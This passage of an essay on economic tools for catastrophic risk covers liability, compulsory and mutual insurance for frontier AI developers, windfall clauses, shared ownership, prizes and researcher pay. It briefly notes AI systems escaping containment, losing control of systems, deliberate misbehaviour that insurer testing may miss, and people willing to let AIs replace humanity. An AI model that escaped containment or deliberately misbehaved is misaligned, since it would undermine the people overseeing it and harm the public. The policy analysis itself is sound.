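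Neither kind of bond gives anyone a new reason to avoid extinction, because owners and investors would be dead and unaffected by the loss of their money. A charge that the developer pays whether or not disaster occurs would give it such a reason. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and $8 trillion for a one-in-10,000 chance, which would amount to a ban for any company. The tax would depend on the same uncertain estimates as N, but an official would have to make them without evidence from an accident that revealed the risk.

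In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie worked out a charge of this kind for research on dangerous pathogens. In 2012 several research groups reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. The US government suspended funding for such experiments and commissioned a study from the firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only qualitatively, which made the two hard to compare.

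Farquhar and colleagues would let the scientists who already judge grant applications assess a project's benefits, and would add the expected harm to its price. An experiment might cost $1 million and have a one-in-100-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is another $1 million, so the funder should approve the experiment only if it is worth at least $2 million. If safer equipment would cut the risk by 90%, the laboratory could save money by paying anything less than $900,000 for it.

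Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie offer two ways to set the price of risk. In one, laboratories are strictly liable for accidents and must buy insurance, so that insurers estimate the risk. They argue against requiring proof of negligence by citing Pirbright in England, where badly maintained drains led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Prosecutors could not recover damages because they couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, and the cost fell on the government, farmers and shoppers. In an earlier working paper, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (2016), the three suggest that because universities usually cover their own accident losses, their financial planners may never look at the risk of a particular experiment.

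In the other version, a public body assesses the risk and charges the laboratory for it. The charge also covers misuse by a terrorist who learns from a published paper, where a court might never establish who was responsible. The Gryphon study found that such deliberate misuse was at least as large a danger as accidents. But officials who set the charge lose nothing if they get it wrong, and laboratories would lobby them to set it low.

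Either version could backfire if laboratories that report near misses pay more the next year, because they would then stop reporting them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums in response to such reports. That protects reporting, but it stops insurers from using some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless.

### When insurance makes firms safer

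Judgment-proof firms, which can't pay the full damages they might owe, won't buy enough insurance by choice. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of his premium on losses his victims would otherwise have borne. Most of the proposals therefore make insurance compulsory. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how insurers adjust premiums when firms take precautions.

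Suppose a developer has $20 billion and faces a 1 per cent chance of an accident for which it would owe $100 billion. A precaution costing $300 million would halve the chance.

| The developer's position | What the precaution saves it | Does it pay $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Owns enough to pay the full damages | $500 million | Yes |
| Has $20 billion and no insurance | $100 million | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that follows the risk | $500 million | Yes |
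| Fully insured, with a fixed premium | $0 | No |

The last row is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the precaution cost only $50 million, the uninsured developer would buy it but one with a fixed premium would not, so compulsory insurance can leave the public less safe than no insurance. Shavell's 2005 paper concludes more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they can't.

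In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout tries to predict which effect will be larger. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could profit from the policies he recommends. He states that it did not fund the research.

He starts with what already makes firms too careless. They may be judgment-proof, expect a government bailout, be racing for customers, or have overconfident founders. The worse these distortions are, the more an insurer could help. Insurance also adds moral hazard, but insurers can counter this by making the firm pay the first part of any loss, charging riskier firms more, inspecting them, refusing cover, or paying for safety research that no single firm would fund. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance reduces harm.

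Trout expects the largest improvement for catastrophes that strike people who aren't the developer's customers. A firm loses sales when its product injures its own buyers, so it already has some incentive to prevent those injuries. But if an AI system attacks a hospital that never used it, the developer's customers may hardly notice. Trout finds that most of the distortions he lists are present among frontier developers, including a race for market share and safety research whose benefits spill over to rivals.

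He does not think that insurers would realize this potential by themselves. He proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic harms that policies usually exclude, which he thinks would be better than requiring every AI company to buy an ordinary policy. Under his proposal, a developer could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then only be insuring itself. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, so that they would pay for one another's accidents.

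Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue that a mutual insurer owned by AI developers would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Kvist and Dattani work for the same insurance company. If five equal members shared a loss of $100 billion, each would pay $20 billion, so each would have a strong reason to check on the others. They would also have the expertise to do it. In an article for Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a related arrangement, shared residual liability, in which the other frontier developers would owe the rest when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible firm can pay.

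If developers in a race share losses equally, each will pay the same $20 billion whether its own system or a rival's causes the accident, so the payment gives it no reason to let the rival go first. The shared catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model for the same reason. The mutual can correct this by charging reckless members more or refusing to cover them. But its members are also its owners, and if all of them are racing, they may agree to be lenient with one another.

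### Whether insurers would do the job

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom regulate well. Trout summarizes the sceptics' evidence that insurers have failed to curb moral hazard, failed to coordinate, and tried to win customers by charging too little for risk. Some have encouraged customers to hide information or complete box-ticking exercises, which protect a firm in court without making it safer. Trout accepts these cases, and both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm. He replies that the successes and failures follow a pattern, so legislators can choose the conditions in which insurance works.

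In 2025, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI, using cyber insurance as a warning. AI and cyber risk are alike in that software changes quickly, attackers adapt to each defence, and an outsider can't easily tell how careful a company is. Shavell expects insurance to weaken care when that care is hard for insurers to observe.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers should test AI systems themselves to avoid the mistakes of cyber insurance. Its more than 30 authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. The report finds that past losses are a poor guide to future ones because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. An insurer would set the premium partly by attacking the system and measuring how often it fails, as cyber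 insurers do when they hire people to break into a client's network. This would let insurers see directly how much care a developer takes, provided that the tests provoke the failures that matter. Testing is more promising for failures that may occur in any conversation, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, than for rare and deliberate misbehaviour.

The tests would not solve the problem of correlated losses. House fires usually happen independently, so insurers can spread the risk over many houses. But three companies supply the underlying models for over 80 per cent of AI deployments, and a flaw in one of their models could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

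Insurers have no past claims to help them price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellites had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to understand. Policies would last a year, and a large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

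Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. When disasters are rare, those losses can take a very long time to appear. If the true yearly risk is 1 per cent, an insurer that charges a tenth of the right price has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and in the meantime it will have taken customers from more careful insurers. That is a good reason to prefer Trout's single specialized insurer, which cannot lose business to a cheaper one, but it would also have no competitors to correct it if it charged too much or too little.

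Weil agrees that premiums are a poor guide to the most extreme risks. An insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has no more at stake in the end of the world than a paid auditor does. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. The government could also share very large losses, as the US government does for terrorism, where the law caps total payments at $100 billion a year. Farquhar and colleagues warn that firms may take too many risks if someone else covers all losses above a limit. A public guarantee for AI could have that effect unless developers pay for it.

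Weil's main defence is that security against theft, containment during tests and close monitoring of AI agents reduce both the losses that insurers can cover and the danger of a catastrophe that nobody could cover. He points to a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI, where the failures were weakened safeguards and broken containment. His argument is convincing for disasters that begin with such failures, but not for a danger that leaves ordinary insurance claims unchanged, because the insurer would have no financial reason to look for it.

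Daniel Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it do the same for severe AI risks. This would produce estimates without waiting for claims, and the estimates would at least show how much insurers disagree.

### The insurers' retreat in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that most insurance against AI harm in 2026 is unintended "silent coverage" under older cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers have not priced this coverage, and many seem relaxed about it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing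 autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI from their policies. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to do this, and by November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which vague wording could leave claims in dispute. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, complained in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

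This retreat is some evidence for the sceptics, since the insurers who would have to price AI risk are trying to avoid it. It is weaker evidence against a compulsory scheme. Ordinary insurers are avoiding the risks of thousands of businesses that use AI, while Trout's mutual would cover a handful of developers with their own money. When insurance is voluntary, a company that is refused cover can also deploy its system anyway and leave some of the risk with its victims. Under a mandate, the refusal would stop the deployment. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, that is a sign the system is working.

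Many supporters of AI insurance want it more to speed up AI adoption than to restrain reckless companies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures that would make insurance accelerate adoption. Trout and colleagues likewise hope for policies with limits in the billions by 2030, and cite a survey in which 60 per cent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. Insurance could serve both aims if it sped up careful companies and slowed reckless ones. But a scheme designed mainly to increase adoption would face pressure to keep premiums low.

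### The law at the end of 2026

Insurers pay only what their customers owe, so all these schemes depend on liability law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to advisers in California, whose draft had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

In the United States, the Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. As Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than regulation. But few precedents show how careful developers must be, or how courts should divide the blame between a developer and a customer who told the system what to do. A developer that expects to shift the blame to its customer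 has less reason to prevent the harm.

Negligence law may be stricter than developers assume. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts can find a firm's conduct unreasonable even if it is common practice in the industry. A developer could therefore lose a case for ignoring a voluntary standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, even if its rivals ignored it too.

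Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability should come first because it directly addresses the risks that developers impose on others. It works slowly in either role. If AI advances faster than cases move through the courts, developers will make their most dangerous decisions before they know the rules.

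State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports could help plaintiffs show what a developer knew and help insurers set premiums. In Congress, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

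A revised European Union product liability directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares someone who sells an AI tool to a kettle manufacturer, who owes compensation for harm from a defect even when not at fault. The seller can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates. The directive covers injuries to people but not money that an AI agent loses for its user (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Each country has to write the rules into its own law, and as of 4 December Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

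The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Recent incidents have raised the question of who pays when an AI agent does harm during testing, before it goes on sale. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the European Parliament was split.

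Compulsory insurance for frontier developers remains a proposal. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that may approve up to five such auditors, whose certificates would help a company in court, and Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have gone further and shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed.

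Weil objects that a developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. He contrasts them with Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He says an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could replace the auditors with insurers.

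## The case for rewarding safety through ownership, prizes and pay

Liability and insurance make a company pay for the harm it does. Owners may have a reason to look ahead even without lawsuits, because an asset's price depends on the income buyers expect from it.

### What an owner stands to lose

A farmer about to retire could exhaust his soil for one last big harvest. Suppose this would earn him an extra $30,000 but cost the farm $5,000 of income every year afterwards. A buyer who wants a 5 per cent return would then pay $100,000 less for the farm, so the farmer looks after soil he will never plant again. A politician in her final term has nothing similar to sell, so some people expect owners to take a longer view than governments.

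The argument works only for damage to the farm itself, and only if a buyer can detect it. If the farmer's chemicals poison a river downstream, the sale price stays the same. The price also depends little on the distant future. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, less than a tenth of the value of a steady income comes from the years after the first fifty.

An AI company worth $1 trillion might have a new system with a 99 per cent chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, so the danger takes $10 billion off the company's expected value, while the chance of success adds $49.5 billion. The share price should therefore rise if the company deploys the system. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm to the world is $800 trillion, 80,000 times the loss reflected in the share price.

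### The Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a contract that would spread the gains from AI more widely than the prize sharing in Tan's model. An AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever reached an unprecedented level, such as 1 per cent of the world's annual output. They illustrate it with a scale that works like income tax:

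| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Part of the slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is expected to be $268 trillion, would give away $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. Apple's profits in 2018 were 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

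Any company can sign on its own, and signing early is cheap. If a company has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, the promise costs it about $650 million in today's terms, at a discount rate of 10 per cent. In return, it might attract better staff and face less risk of a government seizing its profits. A company that already expected a windfall would be much less willing to sign.

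O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to share wealth, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that it could also slow a race. The paper adds the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its rival has less to gain from overtaking.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and the leader is 0.4 ahead on the model's scale. Both value a donated dollar at 60 cents. If a safe victory with no donation is worth 1, their formulas give:

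| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Value of the race to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.51 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 71 per cent, because it would rather have a smaller prize for certain than a larger one that it will probably destroy. The clause becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous. With five equally hostile companies that don't yet know who is ahead, each would gain from a pledge of the entire prize even if it valued a donated dollar at only 7 cents. But a leader far enough ahead to win safely gains nothing by signing.

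The donation rates in the original proposal are too low to have much of this effect. A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would donate about a tenth of them, which in the example lowers the risk only from 60 to 57 per cent. To slow the race, all the serious competitors would have to pledge most of the prize. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a clause that takes effect only once everyone has signed.

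They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw as they learned who was ahead. The temptation to withdraw is greater after the race, when the winner has a working system and no longer needs its rivals to hold back. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), the AI safety researcher pointed out that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. If the clause's drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. A commenter replied that extra lawyers add less and less once a company has hired the best ones.

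O'Keefe and colleagues would count subsidiaries' profits and treat the sale of a valuable AI system as profit. Small early payments would make it hard for a company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. These are sensible answers to accounting tricks, but they assume the winner still has to obey a court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise.

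Handing over shares now avoids some of this difficulty, because the recipients don't have to wait for a future management to pay. Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026 (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A government stake would create a conflict of interest, because the government would lose money when strict rules reduced the share price.

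Stakes of this size would hardly affect a race. Even if the whole 5 per cent went to the losing competitor, it would raise the racing threshold in Tan's example only from 12.5 to 13.9. The US senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposes a compulsory one-time tax of 50 per cent, which companies would pay into a fund as stock. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that the fund would hold voting shares and that Sanders's office valued it at $7 trillion. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* objects to voluntary deals partly because this administration or the next could undo them.

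### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. In one version, a single American company leads, and each foreign country can own up to perhaps 20 per cent of it. The company could reserve shares with extra votes for countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. The American government would still set safety standards and could block a dangerous system, but would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell.

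Letting rival countries buy shares in AI companies requires less agreement than creating a new international organization. The companies have to accept outside shareholders, the host government has to let foreigners buy and keep their shares, and rival countries only have to decide that the investment is worthwhile. Companies would get capital, and rivals would get some profit and influence without having to win the AI race. Part of this arrangement already exists through stock markets and pension funds. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from the AI boom long before any national fund exists.

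The weak point is the host government's promise not to confiscate the company, because a company with AGI would be very tempting to seize. Bostrom proposes writing the promise into laws and treaties and spreading data centres across several countries. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down if too many of those governments withheld their approval. He also relies on rich and powerful shareholders to oppose confiscation, much as mining companies in unstable countries take on prominent local families as co-investors. But the same shareholders would have a reason to oppose a pause that reduced their profits.

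Wide ownership could change what the owners want. If a million people owned equal parts of the trillion-dollar company above, deploying the risky system would earn each of them $39,500 on average. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each, so they should vote against deployment. With only 10,000 owners, each would gain almost $4 million and might well vote in favour. But real holdings are far from equal, and investors often leave voting to fund managers. Bostrom notes that three large managers control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

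As in Tan's example, a minority stake would make rivals only slightly less eager to race, and dividends would not protect a state that fears a rival's AI-driven weapons. Bostrom agrees that investment at today's level would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent. He is not highly confident in the proposal, and offers it for comparison with a state-run "Manhattan project" and other alternatives.

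### When the gains are vast

The engineer Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that there is little point in fighting over shares if AI makes everyone enormously richer. He assumes that each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Suppose two sides start with equal resources and can either split the new total evenly or fight for 90 per cent of it. If a failed fight leaves the aggressor with only what it has now, these are the highest risks of failure worth taking:

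| Growth in total resources | Highest risk worth taking for 90% instead of 50% |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% |
| 10 times | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 8% |

The limit would be lower still if failure meant destruction. Drexler thinks even this scale may overstate the temptation, because most people would care much more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 a year than from $100 million to $200 million.

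This doesn't require a signed agreement, but both sides have to believe in the gains beforehand and expect the other to respect their share. The comparison changes completely if a side expects to get nothing. On the same scale, if resources grow a thousandfold, a guaranteed 1 per cent of them would give the loser about 40 per cent of the satisfaction the winner gets from the other 99. Small guaranteed shares barely matter in Tan's model, because it treats every part of the prize as equally valuable. Drexler's assumption is more realistic for a person's own consumption, while Tan's may fit a company whose shareholders want as much profit as possible.

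Drexler concedes that vast wealth won't satisfy people who want status or power over others. He believes that countries could defend themselves even if some were much richer, but leaves the details for further work. His argument depends on those details, because a country that can't defend its share has to trust the winner to honor it.

### Paying for public goods

Sharing the gains makes racing less attractive but does not pay anyone to build vaccines or monitor rivers for pathogens. An assurance contract is one way to raise money for such work. Each person promises to pay only if enough others do, so nobody wastes money on a project that too few people fund. But someone who expects the contract to fail still has no reason to sign it.

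The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in 1998, which was to pay a bonus to those who sign if the project fails. Suppose ten laboratories would each gain $150,000 from a shared monitoring station that costs $1 million. An organizer offers to build it if all ten agree to pay $110,000. If any of them refuses, those who signed pay nothing and receive $5,000 each. One laboratory's choices are:

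| What the other nine do | It signs | It refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | Gains $40,000 | Gains nothing |
| At least one refuses | Gains $5,000 | Gains nothing |

Signing is better whatever the others do. If all ten see this, the organizer never pays the bonus and earns $100,000 for the trouble.

The result holds only if every signature is necessary. If eight were enough, a laboratory that expected eight others to sign would gain $150,000 by refusing and only $40,000 by signing. Requiring all 100 million people in the earlier example to sign would be hopeless, because one person could stop the project by refusing. The method is better suited to small groups, such as a handful of AI companies that would each fund safety research if the others did. The organizer must also know roughly what the project is worth to each participant and be able to pay the bonuses.

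Prizes let a funder pay for a result without having to guess who will achieve it. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 billion has a reason to spend up to $100 million trying. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to supply people who could not afford the usual price. Regulators can test whether a vaccine meets the required standard. But the conditions for a prize for safe superintelligence are much harder to write, because a system might pass every test and still be dangerous.

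Retroactive funding rewards projects after people can see what they achieved. If a foundation is likely to pay $10 million for successful safety work, an investor who thinks a project has a 20 per cent chance of success could put in up to $2 million now in return for the eventual payment. But someone who prevents a pandemic may never be able to prove it, so the foundation might reward visible successes and miss the most important ones.

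This method can also encourage reckless projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $100 million of harm. If the foundation pays $10 million for the good outcome and charges nothing for the bad one, the project is worth $5 million to investors, though it does $45 million of harm on average. Investors, like shareholders, can lose only what they put in. A careful funder would therefore base payment on the good that people could reasonably have expected from the project, given its risks, and not only on how it turned out.

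Somebody still has to provide the money for prizes and retroactive funding. A selfish donor has no more reason to fund a prize than the woman in the first example had to give her $1,000, so these methods mostly help governments and altruists spend well.

### Why betting markets misprice extinction

Betting markets would reveal little about the risk of human extinction, although in theory they could show how much danger people see and reward those who judge it correctly. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless even to someone who is sure it will, because no winner could collect. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every future where anyone can spend the money, so a selfish buyer would value it almost like a safe bond.

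One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky was in effect borrowing at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If he could otherwise borrow at 2 per cent above inflation, the bet is worthwhile for him if he thinks the chance of AI ending the world by then is above about 35 per cent. For larger sums, the optimist would also have to trust the pessimist not to spend the money and default.

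Interest rates might give a similar signal, as the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023. People have less reason to save if they expect the world to end, which should push rates up. But the same is true if they expect AI to make them rich, so a high rate could reflect either expectation. Markets can do better with smaller disasters, because the winners can still collect, but someone who had bet on a disaster would then profit by causing it.

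### Careers and pay

For most researchers, the market that matters is the job market. Capability work, which makes AI systems more powerful, usually offers higher pay and the chance to start a company. Its results are also easier to measure, so good work is recognized quickly. Safety work may earn a researcher respect for helping others, but colleagues can find it hard to tell whether it makes anyone safer. Since some research serves both purposes, a researcher can also persuade herself that a better-paid capability job is really about safety.

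Suppose someone would earn $250,000 a year less in a safety job than in a capability job, and a year of her safety work would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 to her and $80 billion to everyone alive. Self-interest clearly favours the capability job, but she would choose the safety job if she gave other people's gains only about three millionths of the weight she gives her own, compared with a tenth for the $1,000 gift. If her work lowered the risk by one in a billion, the weight would have to be about a third of 1 per cent. Her main difficulty would be believing that her work has even this much effect, because she will probably never find out.

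Some people accept lower pay to work for an employer they approve of. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent less than firms with a poor one. This gives companies a selfish reason to be responsible, or at least to appear responsible.

Owning shares in the company sharpens the conflict. If a safety researcher owns $5 million of her employer's stock, a delay that lowers the price by 10 per cent costs her $500,000, while cutting the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 to her. Some employees still appeal publicly for slower development, so not everyone puts the money first.

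Companies can tie pay to safety, but there is little evidence on whether this prevents catastrophes. In 2024, after hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft said that a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. The effect of such bonuses depends heavily on what the board measures. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's oil rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people, yet the company called 2010 the best year for safety in its history and paid executives two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus. The formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole company, so one disaster did not outweigh many small improvements. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

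An AI company could make the same mistake by paying bonuses for reducing a chatbot's false answers while the danger of losing control of its systems grew. Making executives wait ten years before selling their shares would give them more to lose from a disaster in that time. But they would still want to win the race, because their shares would be worth most if their company came first.

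## The case that self-interest is not enough

Bonds, bonuses and liability work on people who want to stay alive and keep their money, but a few people care about neither. Some critics worry instead that payments and fines weaken the consciences of people who would have behaved well without them. Others point out that a world of well-managed selfishness might survive and still turn out far worse than it could have been.

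### When a handful of people is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts by observing that humanity was lucky that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If physicists had discovered that a battery, some metal and a little glass were enough, any science student could have destroyed a city.

The hypothesis is that if invention continues, we will eventually find a technology of this kind, and it will almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments have become far better at policing their citizens and cooperating with each other. By devastation Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be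 confident that it is false.

Punishment can't protect a world where a few people could destroy civilization, because some would do it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". They might act out of hatred, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and probably would have used them.

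If willing people are as likely as anyone else to acquire the means, the chance that at least one person is both willing and able is:

| People able to do it | One in a million is willing | One in 10 million is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Reducing the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe helps exactly as much as keeping the technology in fewer hands, but a modest reduction in either achieves little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing people would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or 10,000. There are four tenfold steps between those numbers. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each step, halving the number of willing people covers less than a third of one step.

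In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the number of people in this residual as fixed. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of them, so limiting totalitarianism would reduce their number. He also proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, which is weak evidence about real terrorists. But he makes a good point that surveillance could radicalize some of the people it is supposed to stop.

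The figure of one in a million may also be too high for the worst cases. Bostrom applies it to people who would destroy a city, many of whom would be fighting for a nation or faith they want to see survive. Fewer would release a pathogen they expected to kill everyone.

Self-interest can still help stop people who don't care what happens to them, if they have to buy something from people who do. A man who wants to make a plague doesn't fear prison, but the company that sells him synthetic DNA fears losing its licence. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. This would not work in the imaginary world of easy bombs, where the ingredients are in every kitchen. The only general solution he sees there is surveillance good enough to catch people while they are still preparing. He pictures everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by software,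 at a cost of perhaps $140 per person a year. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom also describes dangers from ordinary selfish people. In one example, an activity saves everyone who does it a small share of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2 per cent, that would help only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. A tax slightly larger than the saving would work at any level, so incentives are a better remedy here than greater altruism, if somebody has the power to impose the tax.

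### People who might accept being replaced

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) sets out the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's concern that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and in particular towards the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing. If AI systems can be conscious, their wellbeing counts too. They might feel more pleasure than people do and use less energy, and there could be vastly more of them. The total would then be highest in a universe that gave nearly everything to AIs, whether or not it had any humans in it.

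This could lead to a gamble. Suppose someone considers a future full of happy AI minds a thousand times as good as one that humans control. A project with only a 1 per cent chance of producing that future would be worth ten human futures to him, even if it would otherwise kill everyone. Threatening his life or his shares would hardly change that calculation.

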